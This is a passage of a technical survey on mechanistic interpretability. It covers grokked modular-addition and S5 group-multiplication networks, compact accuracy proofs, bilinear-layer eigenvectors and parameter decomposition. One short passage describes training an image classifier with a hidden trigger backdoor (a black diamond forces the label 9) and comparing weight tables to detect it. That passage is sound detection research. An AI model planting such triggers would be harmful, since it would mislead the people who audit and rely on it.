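Swaroop's most striking experiment used networks that had failed to generalise. They were trained with 30% of the labels wrong, and their accuracy on new pairs was 0.4%. He read off each unit's main frequency and phases, then replaced its weights with ideal waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs. This raised accuracy to 95.8%. Using cosine waves for the input weights too gave 94.3%, so most of the recovery came from the frequencies and phases rather than the wave's shape. Rebuilding networks that had only just memorised clean training data raised accuracy from 0% to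 85%.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The experiment shows that the weights contain the right frequencies and phases early on, but not that the network was using them to add, because the rebuilding also removed the biases and set every wave to the same size. Restoring the learned sizes and biases lowered the 85% to 55%.

Swaroop did not test the integration reading, and differences between his networks and Yip and colleagues' limit the comparison. An exact square wave has 81% of its variance in its main frequency, and its second-largest component is at three times that frequency. Most of Yip and colleagues' units had more than 96% of their variance in the main frequency, and their second component was usually at twice that frequency. Their cosine formula therefore still fits the networks they studied. However, the square-wave result means that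 not all ReLU networks trained on this task produce a cosine with its negative half cut off. The ReLU alone doesn't determine the shape, since He and colleagues' ReLU network learned weights that matched cosines almost perfectly. The two studies also differed in the share of pairs used for training and in whether a and b had the same incoming weights, so the reason for the square waves is still unclear.

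## Three explanations of the same group-multiplication networks

Addition mod p is an example of a finite group, a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule satisfies (xy)z = x(yz). Combining any element with the identity leaves it unchanged, and every element x has an inverse x⁻¹ that combines with x to give the identity. The permutations of a row of objects also form a group, where xy means doing y first and then x. The order matters. If x swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2 and y swaps those in positions 2 and 3, then xy moves the first object to position 2, while yx moves it to position 3.

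The group S5 contains the 120 permutations of five objects. Three research teams trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to combine them. The network receives x and y and gives every possible answer z a score:

f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each hidden unit has separate incoming weights l and r for the two inputs, and outgoing weights u. The networks typically had 128 hidden units and were trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, after which they also answered almost all the remaining pairs correctly. The teams found compatible patterns in the weights but explained the computation differently.

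### Units that carry matrices

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining elements becomes matrix multiplication, ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). For example, we can put three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each permutation of the objects is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, and we can write it as a 2 × 2 matrix. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, and two of them matter most here. The standard representation extends the triangle example to five objects, placing them at the corners of a regular simplex in four dimensions and assigning a 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation. The sign representation assigns a single number to each permutation, 1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if it is made of an odd number.

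Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. Convert x and y to the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. Score each z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹).

The trace is largest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, so it is 4 for the identity and 2 for a single swap.

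In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The incoming weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. Of the 128 units, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign, and 2 were never active. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrices ρ(xy) almost perfectly from the hidden activations. Removing the standard ρ(xy) directions from the activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

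Chughtai and colleagues had less evidence for how the ReLUs multiply the matrices. The ρ(xy) directions accounted for only 11% of the variance in the standard units' activations, and another 12% matched none of the expected terms. They worked out the multiplication explicitly only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

### Units that detect blocks of permutations

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup of S5. Each subgroup divides the full group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each position the fifth object can end up in.

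Most units had incoming weights that were nearly constant within such blocks. In one of their examples, l(x) depends only on which position x moves to position 1, and r(y) depends only on where y moves the object in position 5:

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x) if x moves k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| r(y) if y moves 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when k is the same for both. In that case y moves the fifth object to position k and x moves it on to position 1, so xy belongs to the block of permutations that move 5 to 1. If the sum is positive or negative, xy is outside the block. A positive sum turns the unit on, but the ReLU sets a negative sum to zero, the same output as when the numbers cancel, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. The outgoing weights are lower for answers inside the block than for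 those outside it, so an active unit favors answers outside the block. There are 25 blocks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together they identify every permutation.

In the median S5 network, the variance within blocks was less than a hundred-thousandth of the total variance for 104 of the 128 units. When Stander and colleagues deleted the units that didn't follow blocks at all, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation. They also pointed out that S5 has 156 subgroups, so subgroups and irreducible representations can't correspond one to one.

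### One unit for each pair of vectors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, noticed that the matrices in these networks rearrange a finite set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set. In the triangle example, the ρ-set contains the vectors to the three corners. They extracted the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on permutations of four objects. The standard representation of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors, b₁ to b₅. If x moves k to position j, then ρ(x) maps bₖ to bⱼ.

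Their circuit has one unit for every pair (i, j), which makes 25 units, and one further vector a that all the units share. Apart from scaling, the weights of unit (i, j) are

l(x) = bᵢ · ρ(x)a
r(y) = −a · ρ(y)bⱼ
u(z) = −bᵢ · ρ(z)bⱼ

Let αₖ be the inner product a · bₖ. If x moves position k to i, and y moves position j to m, then l(x) = αₖ and r(y) = −αₘ, so the unit's pre-activation is αₖ − αₘ. With α = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), i = 1 and j = 5, this is the unit in the table above.

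To add up the units, we can relabel each one by its k and m instead of its i and j. For any given x and y, the 25 pairs (i, j) match the 25 pairs (k, m) one to one. Since bᵢ = ρ(x)bₖ and bⱼ = ρ(y⁻¹)bₘ, the outgoing weight becomes −bₖ · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)bₘ. The whole circuit then computes

f(z | x, y) = −Σₖ Σₘ bₖ · ρ(w)bₘ × ReLU(αₖ − αₘ), where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

The inputs and the answer now appear only through w, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same list of scores, assigned to the answers in a different order.

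For the standard representation, we can also check that the correct answer wins. With suitable scaling, bₖ · bₘ is 0.8 if k = m and −0.2 otherwise, so the sum reduces to

f = C − Σₘ ReLU(α_w(m) − αₘ)

where C is a constant and w(m) is the position to which w moves m. If z is correct, every term in the sum is zero and the score is C. If z is wrong and the five α values differ, w moves at least one position to another with a higher α, which lowers the score. With the values above, the correct answer scores 8 and no wrong answer scores more than 6.

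The ρ-set account also helps explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than another one of the same dimension, a question they had left open. The other representation needs a set of at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 units, while the standard one needs 25. The six-dimensional representation needs at least 20 vectors and 400 units, more than these networks have, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned it.

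### The sign circuit

The sign representation needs only two units. Let s(x) be the sign of x. The circuit is

f(z | x, y) = s(z) − s(z) · ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) − s(z) · ReLU(s(y) − s(x))

where the first term is the output bias. The activations and scores are:

| x | y | First unit | Second unit | Score if z is even | Score if z is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
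| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At most one unit is on, and the activations add up to |s(x) − s(y)|, so the score is s(z) × (1 − |s(x) − s(y)|). The term in parentheses is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ, so it equals s(x)s(y), the sign of xy. These are the same two units as in the exclusive-or network with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), as expected, since xy is odd exactly when only one of x and y is odd.

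All three accounts describe this circuit correctly. It multiplies two 1 × 1 matrices, it distinguishes the block of even permutations from the block of odd ones, and its ρ-set consists of the numbers 1 and −1. But it gives the same score to all 60 permutations with the correct sign, so the network needs other circuits to choose among them.

### Evidence that fitted more than one account

Much of the evidence for the representation and coset accounts couldn't distinguish between them. Suppose a network scored z by counting how many of the 25 blocks contain both z and xy. This count is the number of objects that z and xy move to the same position, which equals the number that z⁻¹xy leaves in place. The trace of z⁻¹xy in the standard representation is always one less than this count. The scores from a network that counts blocks and a network that multiplies matrices would therefore differ only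 by a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection and use it to explain the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had found.

The ρ-set formula makes a different prediction about wrong answers. With the α values above, a wrong answer scores 6 if w swaps positions 1 and 2, but 0 if w swaps positions 1 and 5, although the trace is 2 in both cases. This difference might explain some of the variance in the scores that the traces left unexplained.

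Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by intervening on the networks. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, for example, kept accuracy at 100% and greatly reduced the loss, a result they thought the representation account did not predict. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition mod 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so its networks cannot use cosets in this way. Every intervention still had the same kind of effect as on S5, and using the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

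The ρ-set formula gives a reason for the S5 result. As in the modular-addition proof, the ReLU splits into z/2 and |z|/2. The z/2 part contributes half of Σₘ(α_w(m) − αₘ), which is zero because w only reorders the α values. The scores therefore come entirely from the |z|/2 part, so replacing the ReLU with |z| approximately doubles them and increases confidence when the answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues also prove that incoming weights that belong to one irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup must have the ρ-set form. The two earlier teams' observations about single units were therefore compatible, and together they determined the form of a unit's incoming weights. Neither team had described how the units combine. The derivation above requires a unit for every pair of vectors, a shared vector a, and outgoing weights that match the incoming ones.

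Stander and colleagues had warned that several theories can fit the same observations. Their interventions were meant to identify the correct one, but mostly tested properties that the competing explanations shared.

### A guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs, the method Yip and colleagues had applied to modular addition. Their program takes a trained network and a proposed ρ-set description of it, and works as follows:

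1. Check that the description is a valid set of ρ-set circuits, and build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's correct answer beats the best wrong one. A single pair of inputs is enough, because all pairs produce the same scores in a different order.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
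4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

They applied the program to 100 networks trained on S5. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The saving should grow for larger groups, because the program's running time increases with the square of the group's size, while the time to run every input increases with the cube.

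A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues report no useful bound from the representation account either, but they don't describe a program for it. That account doesn't explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices, so it is hard to see how one could calculate its margin without running the network on the inputs.

### The other 55 networks

In 45 of the remaining 55 networks, Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the ρ-set account was wrong. The other ten fitted the account but had weaker guarantees. In total, 55 of the 100 networks fitted the account, and their guarantees averaged 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, which is 55% of 91.7%, so the guarantees for the 45 networks that didn't fit must have averaged close to zero. Those networks still solved the task, since accuracy averaged 100% over all 100 networks.

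Some of the 45 networks used different vectors a in different units. The relabelling step fails for these networks because the pre-activations still depend on x and y separately. They tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. Other networks lacked units for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining units approximate the full sum the way Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral, but they did not test this.

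All 100 networks had units that matched a single representation and were constant on cosets. This evidence would have suggested that researchers understood every network, including the 45 whose computation no account explains. Results were similar or worse for other groups. The ρ-set account failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% trained on even permutations of five objects.

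A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the program checks the description and the bound holds regardless of how researchers found that description. Wu and colleagues searched for a description several times on each network and kept the best result. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the 0.75 seconds doesn't include the search time.

The coset account's 0% is only weak evidence against it, as with the loose limits for modular addition. The account doesn't specify the exact incoming and outgoing weights, so the program has to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may be stricter than necessary, and they were translating a rival team's account. Because Stander and colleagues had not mentioned the output bias, Wu and colleagues also trained networks without one, but the coset guarantee remained at 0%. The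 choice of quantity also matters, since even the ρ-set account gave no meaningful result when Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy.

### Extensions since 2025

Researchers have since extended both earlier accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes "approximate cosets" for groups without suitable subgroups. An approximate coset contains the elements for which a unit is positive, and the unit's value falls gradually with distance from the centre of the set. Ordinary cosets are a special case. The extended account covers networks that the original coset account could not, including those for addition modulo a prime. However, it specifies the exact weights no more fully than the original did, and that lack of detail had already made the original hard to turn into a proof.

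*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) applies the representation account to multiplication mod n, which isn't a group because some numbers have no inverse. When n = 6, the number 2 has no inverse, but 2 and 4 form a smaller group with 4 as the identity. The paper finds that a transformer's computation appears to divide into parts corresponding to such groups, and that the groups' representations explain a substantial part of the transformer's scores.

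Part of what Wu and colleagues observed has a theoretical explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each unit to a single irreducible representation. They also prove that the unit's incoming weights take the form b · ρ(x)a and that its outgoing weights align with them. The proof assumes small initial scores, training on every pair, and the activation z² instead of the ReLU.

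For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the theorem describes each unit separately. It doesn't show that the vectors b belong to a finite set or that units share the same a, and the accuracy guarantees depend on both. For groups in which order doesn't matter, He and colleagues prove that the units' phases spread evenly over the whole circle. The finite sets in S5 networks may therefore depend on the group, the ReLU or both.

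It is also unclear which representations a particular network will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks starting from very small weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group's elements. But networks with the same encoding can learn different representations if their random starting weights differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it.

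## Bilinear networks decomposed into pairwise input interactions

He and colleagues' proofs used the activation z², whose terms we can multiply out exactly. A bilinear layer has the same advantage. Its units are those of a SwiGLU layer without the curve s, so each one simply multiplies two linear functions of the input:

a(x) = (g · x)(u · x)

The whole hidden layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The rows of W are the units' g vectors and the rows of V are their u vectors, so V here contains incoming weights. A unit with activation z² is the special case where g and u are equal.

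### From hidden units to pairs of inputs

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of inputs:

(g · x)(u · x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢuⱼ xᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(g uᵀ)x

The table g uᵀ, with gᵢuⱼ in row i and column j, is the unit's interaction matrix. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these matrices to decompose the layer in four steps:

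1. Choose an output direction, such as the logit of one class.
2. Multiply each unit's interaction matrix by its outgoing weight in that direction, and add the results to get a matrix Q. The output is now xᵀQx.
3. Replace Q with its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ). This doesn't change the output, because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ and so only the sum of Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ matters.
4. Find the eigenvectors of Q, which are the directions v that Q only stretches or shrinks, so that Qv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue.

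A symmetric matrix with d rows has d perpendicular eigenvectors. If we scale them to length 1, the output is

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + … + λ_d(v_d · x)²

This sum is exact for every input, without gates or regions. If the units have biases, we can append a constant 1 to the input so that Q also contains the linear and constant terms. Unlike an attribution with one number per input coordinate, Q has an entry for the joint effect of each pair of coordinates.

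### One hidden unit with two eigenvectors

The function f = x₁·x₂ needs one hidden unit, with g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and outgoing weight 1. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the symmetric part has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying the symmetric part by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues +½ and −½, and

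x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

On (3, 1), the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. On (3, 0), they are 2.25 and −2.25, so they cancel.

One hidden unit becomes two parts whenever g and u point along different lines. If they have the same length, the eigenvectors lie along g + u and g − u, the directions that Shabalin and Piotrowski used for the two poles of a gated neuron. A network with two hidden units could instead compute the two squares separately. Its units would differ from the first network's, but Q would be the same, because a quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix.

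A single unit that computes (x₁ − x₂)² also solves exclusive or for inputs of 0 and 1, while the ReLU networks needed two units. The square is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

### Eigenvectors of a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used the ten logits as output directions. They displayed each eigenvector as a picture with positive and negative pixels. An input activates the eigenvector strongly if it overlaps with the positive pixels or the negative ones, but not if it overlaps equally with both. The activation raises the logit if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

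For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive, but generally matched shapes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by a reported 0.01%. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), keeping ten of 300 eigenvectors reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

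The pictures were much clearer when the researchers added random noise to the inputs during training. Without it, the eigenvectors emphasised stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. In the workshop paper, adding noise between the layers also raised accuracy slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%.

The top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, depending on model size. This is good evidence of stability, but it mostly shows that the runs learned similar functions, because networks that compute similar functions have similar matrices Q even if their hidden units are very different.

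Looking at a single eigenvector can still be misleading. In the workshop paper, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this effect, but someone who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would conclude that the network confuses 4s with 1s.

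Pearce and colleagues tested the eigenvectors by constructing adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause mistakes when added to a picture. They calculated the masks from the weights, without running the network. Each mask activates one eigenvector in a chosen set but not the others. The masks lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and they made the network mistake more pictures for the intended digit. In a network trained without noise, masks could do this using only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of pictures. The stray pixels in the eigenvectors therefore correspond to a real weakness in the network.

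### Recovering a hidden rule

Pearce and colleagues also tried a public challenge set by Stephen Casper in 2023, in which researchers had to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The classifier labeled a picture "true" if it closely resembled either a particular image of a 1 or that image with light and dark reversed. Researchers had already solved the challenge with a combination of methods, but they needed the original dataset and a hint.

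The method does not work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the hidden 1.

Researchers can compare the explanation with a known rule here, which is rarely possible, but the rule suits the method unusually well. Reversing light and dark in an image is the same as changing its sign, apart from a constant shift, and squaring removes the sign. One squared eigenvector therefore covers both halves of the rule. The network also needed biases to learn the threshold between "true" and "false", and without them it learned patterns that did not generalise.

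### Interactions in language models

A bilinear layer lets researchers look up which pairs of tokens make the model predict a third token. A workshop paper did this for a one-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 interactions that most strongly predicted a quotation mark were between a verb of speech, such as "whisper", and a comma or colon.

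The middle layers of deeper models have no such obvious inputs and outputs, so Pearce and colleagues took both from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer story model, they found an output feature that raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation such as "not". It depends on two kinds of input features, one for negation and one that promotes words such as "bad". The two kinds interact strongly, but each has almost no effect by itself, as in x₁·x₂. The largest eigenvalues are also nearly opposite, at 0.62 and −0.66. Without a negation, the "bad" features activate both eigenvectors about equally and the terms cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive term larger, so the layer promotes "good" instead of "bad".

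These two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 when counting only inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge they cherry-picked this example. In a broader test on three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, again counting only inputs where each feature was active.

The results also depended on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Finding features to apply the interactions to requires data, even though calculating the interactions does not.

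### Output directions and right angles

Each output direction of a layer has its own eigenvectors, so the layer has no single set. Suppose one output is x₁² and another is ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)². Each has one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, (1, 0) for the first and (1, 1)/√2 for the second, and the angle between them is 45°. For the sum of the two outputs, Q has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Its eigenvectors are about (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92), with eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29. The first lies halfway between the two original eigenvectors and the second is perpendicular to it, so neither is one of the directions the network uses to compute its outputs.

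Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are always perpendicular when their eigenvalues differ, so the right angles are not evidence that the network separates its features that way. If the network has one hidden unit for each square, the units describe its computation better than the eigenvectors do.

The choice of output can change the eigenvectors substantially. In the one-layer story model, the eigenvectors for "swim" mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb. Subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs gave new eigenvectors, including one for aquatic animals and a negative one for water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain and puddles. But the top positive eigenvector still combined two contexts, the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes (as in "swimsuit").

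Researchers who don't have an output direction to start from can calculate the most important ones from the weights. For MNIST, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

### Polynomial approximations of ordinary layers

A ReLU network has no exact matrix Q, but a quadratic function can come close to it on typical inputs. Consider a single unit whose pre-activation z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quadratic with the smallest average squared error is about

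ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

The quadratic approximation explains about 97% of the variance in the unit's activation, compared with 73% for the best straight line. It is poor for unusual inputs. At z = 6, for example, it gives about 10.4 instead of 6.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best polynomial approximation of whole one-hidden-layer networks, including gated ones, when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The quadratic part gives a matrix for each output, with eigenvectors as before. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

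That figure comes from artificial inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the digits, not from the digits themselves. It may partly reflect the shape of the ReLU rather than what the network learned, since a quadratic already fits a single unit well. The calculation wasn't entirely in closed form, because an exact solution for 784 pixels would have required a table of about 95 billion numbers. Belrose and Rigg instead started from a simpler case and adjusted the coefficients by training.

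Their intervention on the original network is more convincing. The linear approximation's outputs depend on only ten input directions, which they removed from the test pictures one by one. Removing four reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although a person could still read the digits. Because the directions came from the linear approximation, this is weaker evidence for the quadratic terms and their eigenvectors.

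Higher-degree polynomials would fit better, but the number of coefficients grows so quickly with degree that Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for large layers. They left transformer feed-forward layers to future work.

### Stacks of bilinear layers

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. The workshop paper decomposed stacked bilinear layers from the output backwards, using each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before it. With 300 eigenvectors for each output direction, two layers produce 90,000 eigenvectors for each class.

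Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* by looking for the directions in each layer that most affect the final output. They trained a three-layer bilinear network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and could discard about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy. Decomposing the weights locally required an effective 83 to 229 dimensions at different points in the network, while taking the whole network into account required only 2 to 13. Layer-wise analysis can miss this reduction because a direction can have large weights in its own layer and still hardly affect the output.

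The network's first two layers were nearly linear, because about 90% of their interaction strength involved the constant input. So the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. A network that made full use of its high polynomial degree would probably be much harder to interpret.

Every polynomial, like every quadratic, has a unique symmetric table of coefficients. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two bilinear networks by the cosine similarity of these tables, which they can calculate without data and without writing the tables out in full. In one test, they trained an SVHN classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. This backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on normal test pictures was still 81%.

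They then measured how clearly each method separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on normal pictures gave a difference of 0.09, while comparing the tables gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the digit 9 alone. Comparing outputs on pictures with the diamond worked best, at 0.62, but an auditor would have to discover the trigger first.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, a method that writes an entire ordinary transformer as a single table. The table depends on the input, much as the linear model that a ReLU network applies depends on which region the input falls in.

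### The cost in performance

Exact decomposition requires a bilinear network, and most leading models use other activations. Pearce and colleagues measured the cost of switching by training six-layer story models with three kinds of gated layer. ReGLU uses a ReLU as the gate. The figures are losses, so lower is better:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
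| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model, but each pass took longer. Dooms and colleagues claim equal accuracy for their stacked networks in their abstract, but in their comparison these networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

Researchers can also convert an existing model into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the gates of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long with unchanged gates. As with OpenBox's retrained network, an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original.

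In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained larger language models, with about 500 million parameters, and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. A full decomposition of the model would also require polynomial attention layers, and models with both changes needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Polynomial attention did much worse in smaller models, possibly because Riggs trained those with settings tuned for ordinary attention. Given these uncertainties, he estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention.

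## Splitting the weights into components that cross neurons

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer do not have to correspond to individual hidden units. Parameter decomposition looks for parts of ordinary networks that can also span several hidden units. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that each is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

### A matrix of six weights

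Take a hidden layer with three inputs and two units. Unit 1 adds x₁ and x₃, and unit 2 adds x₂ and x₃. We could treat each unit's row of weights as a component, or make one component for each input:

| | Component A | Component B | Component C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Unit 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

Component C involves both units, and each unit is involved in two components. On the input (0, 0, 1), we could delete A and B without changing the output, while a split by unit would need both rows. The split by input therefore needs fewer parts if most inputs are usually zero, but the split by unit needs fewer if all three are usually nonzero.

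Each component in the table has rank one, meaning that it multiplies a single weighted sum of the inputs by one fixed vector. For example, C adds x₃ to the two units in the proportions (1, 1). The singular value decomposition that Tamura used also gives rank-one components, but it gives only two for this matrix, so it cannot produce A, B and C.

The best components also depend on the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. We can rewrite A + B as the sum of two other rank-one matrices, one with the rows (½, ½, 0) and (½, ½, 0), and one with the rows (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0). The second matrix gives zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so the network needs one component instead of two, although its weights are the same.

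Although the components' weights add up to the network's weights, the effects of deleting each component separately may not add up to the effect of deleting them together. The separate effects of changing each input in the exclusive-or network didn't add up to their joint effect either. Parameter decomposition can therefore identify the weights a network needs for an input, but it doesn't divide the output among them.

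### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It has three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights. This is a narrower use of the word than usual.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible reproduce the network's output on each input.
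- **Simplicity:** each component has low rank and spans few layers.

The requirements have to be applied together. Treating the whole network as one component would be faithful and minimal but not simple, while giving each weight its own component would be faithful and simple but not minimal, because most inputs would need a huge number of components.

APD learns the components by repeating four steps:

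1. Run the original network on some inputs and calculate the slope of the output with respect to every weight.
2. Use these slopes to estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Add up only the components with the largest estimates, and run the network with those weights alone.
4. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original one, the sum of all components stays close to the original weights, and the selected components have lower rank.

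The user chooses how many components to select. In the experiments, this number applied to a batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more components than others.

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Only a few inputs are nonzero at a time, and an input that is zero doesn't use its column of weights, so they treated the five columns as the correct components. APD recovered the columns' directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but its components were about 11% too short.

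### One hundred functions and fifty units

The more interesting test used a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. Most inputs are zero, and the others lie between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A path around the hidden layer supplies xᵢ, so the hidden units only need to compute 100 ReLU functions. A simple solution would compute 50 of the functions with one unit each and leave out the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution would, and it seemed to spread every function over several units.

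Braun and colleagues multiplied each unit's incoming weight from input i by its outgoing weight to output i to see which units took part in function i. They then trained APD with 130 components, because some components stop being used during training. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each of these components used roughly the same units as the original network did for that function.

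They also removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Even when those components were kept, the error was sometimes high, because some components had taken over part of a second function. When the researchers divided the 50 units between two hidden layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than with one layer.

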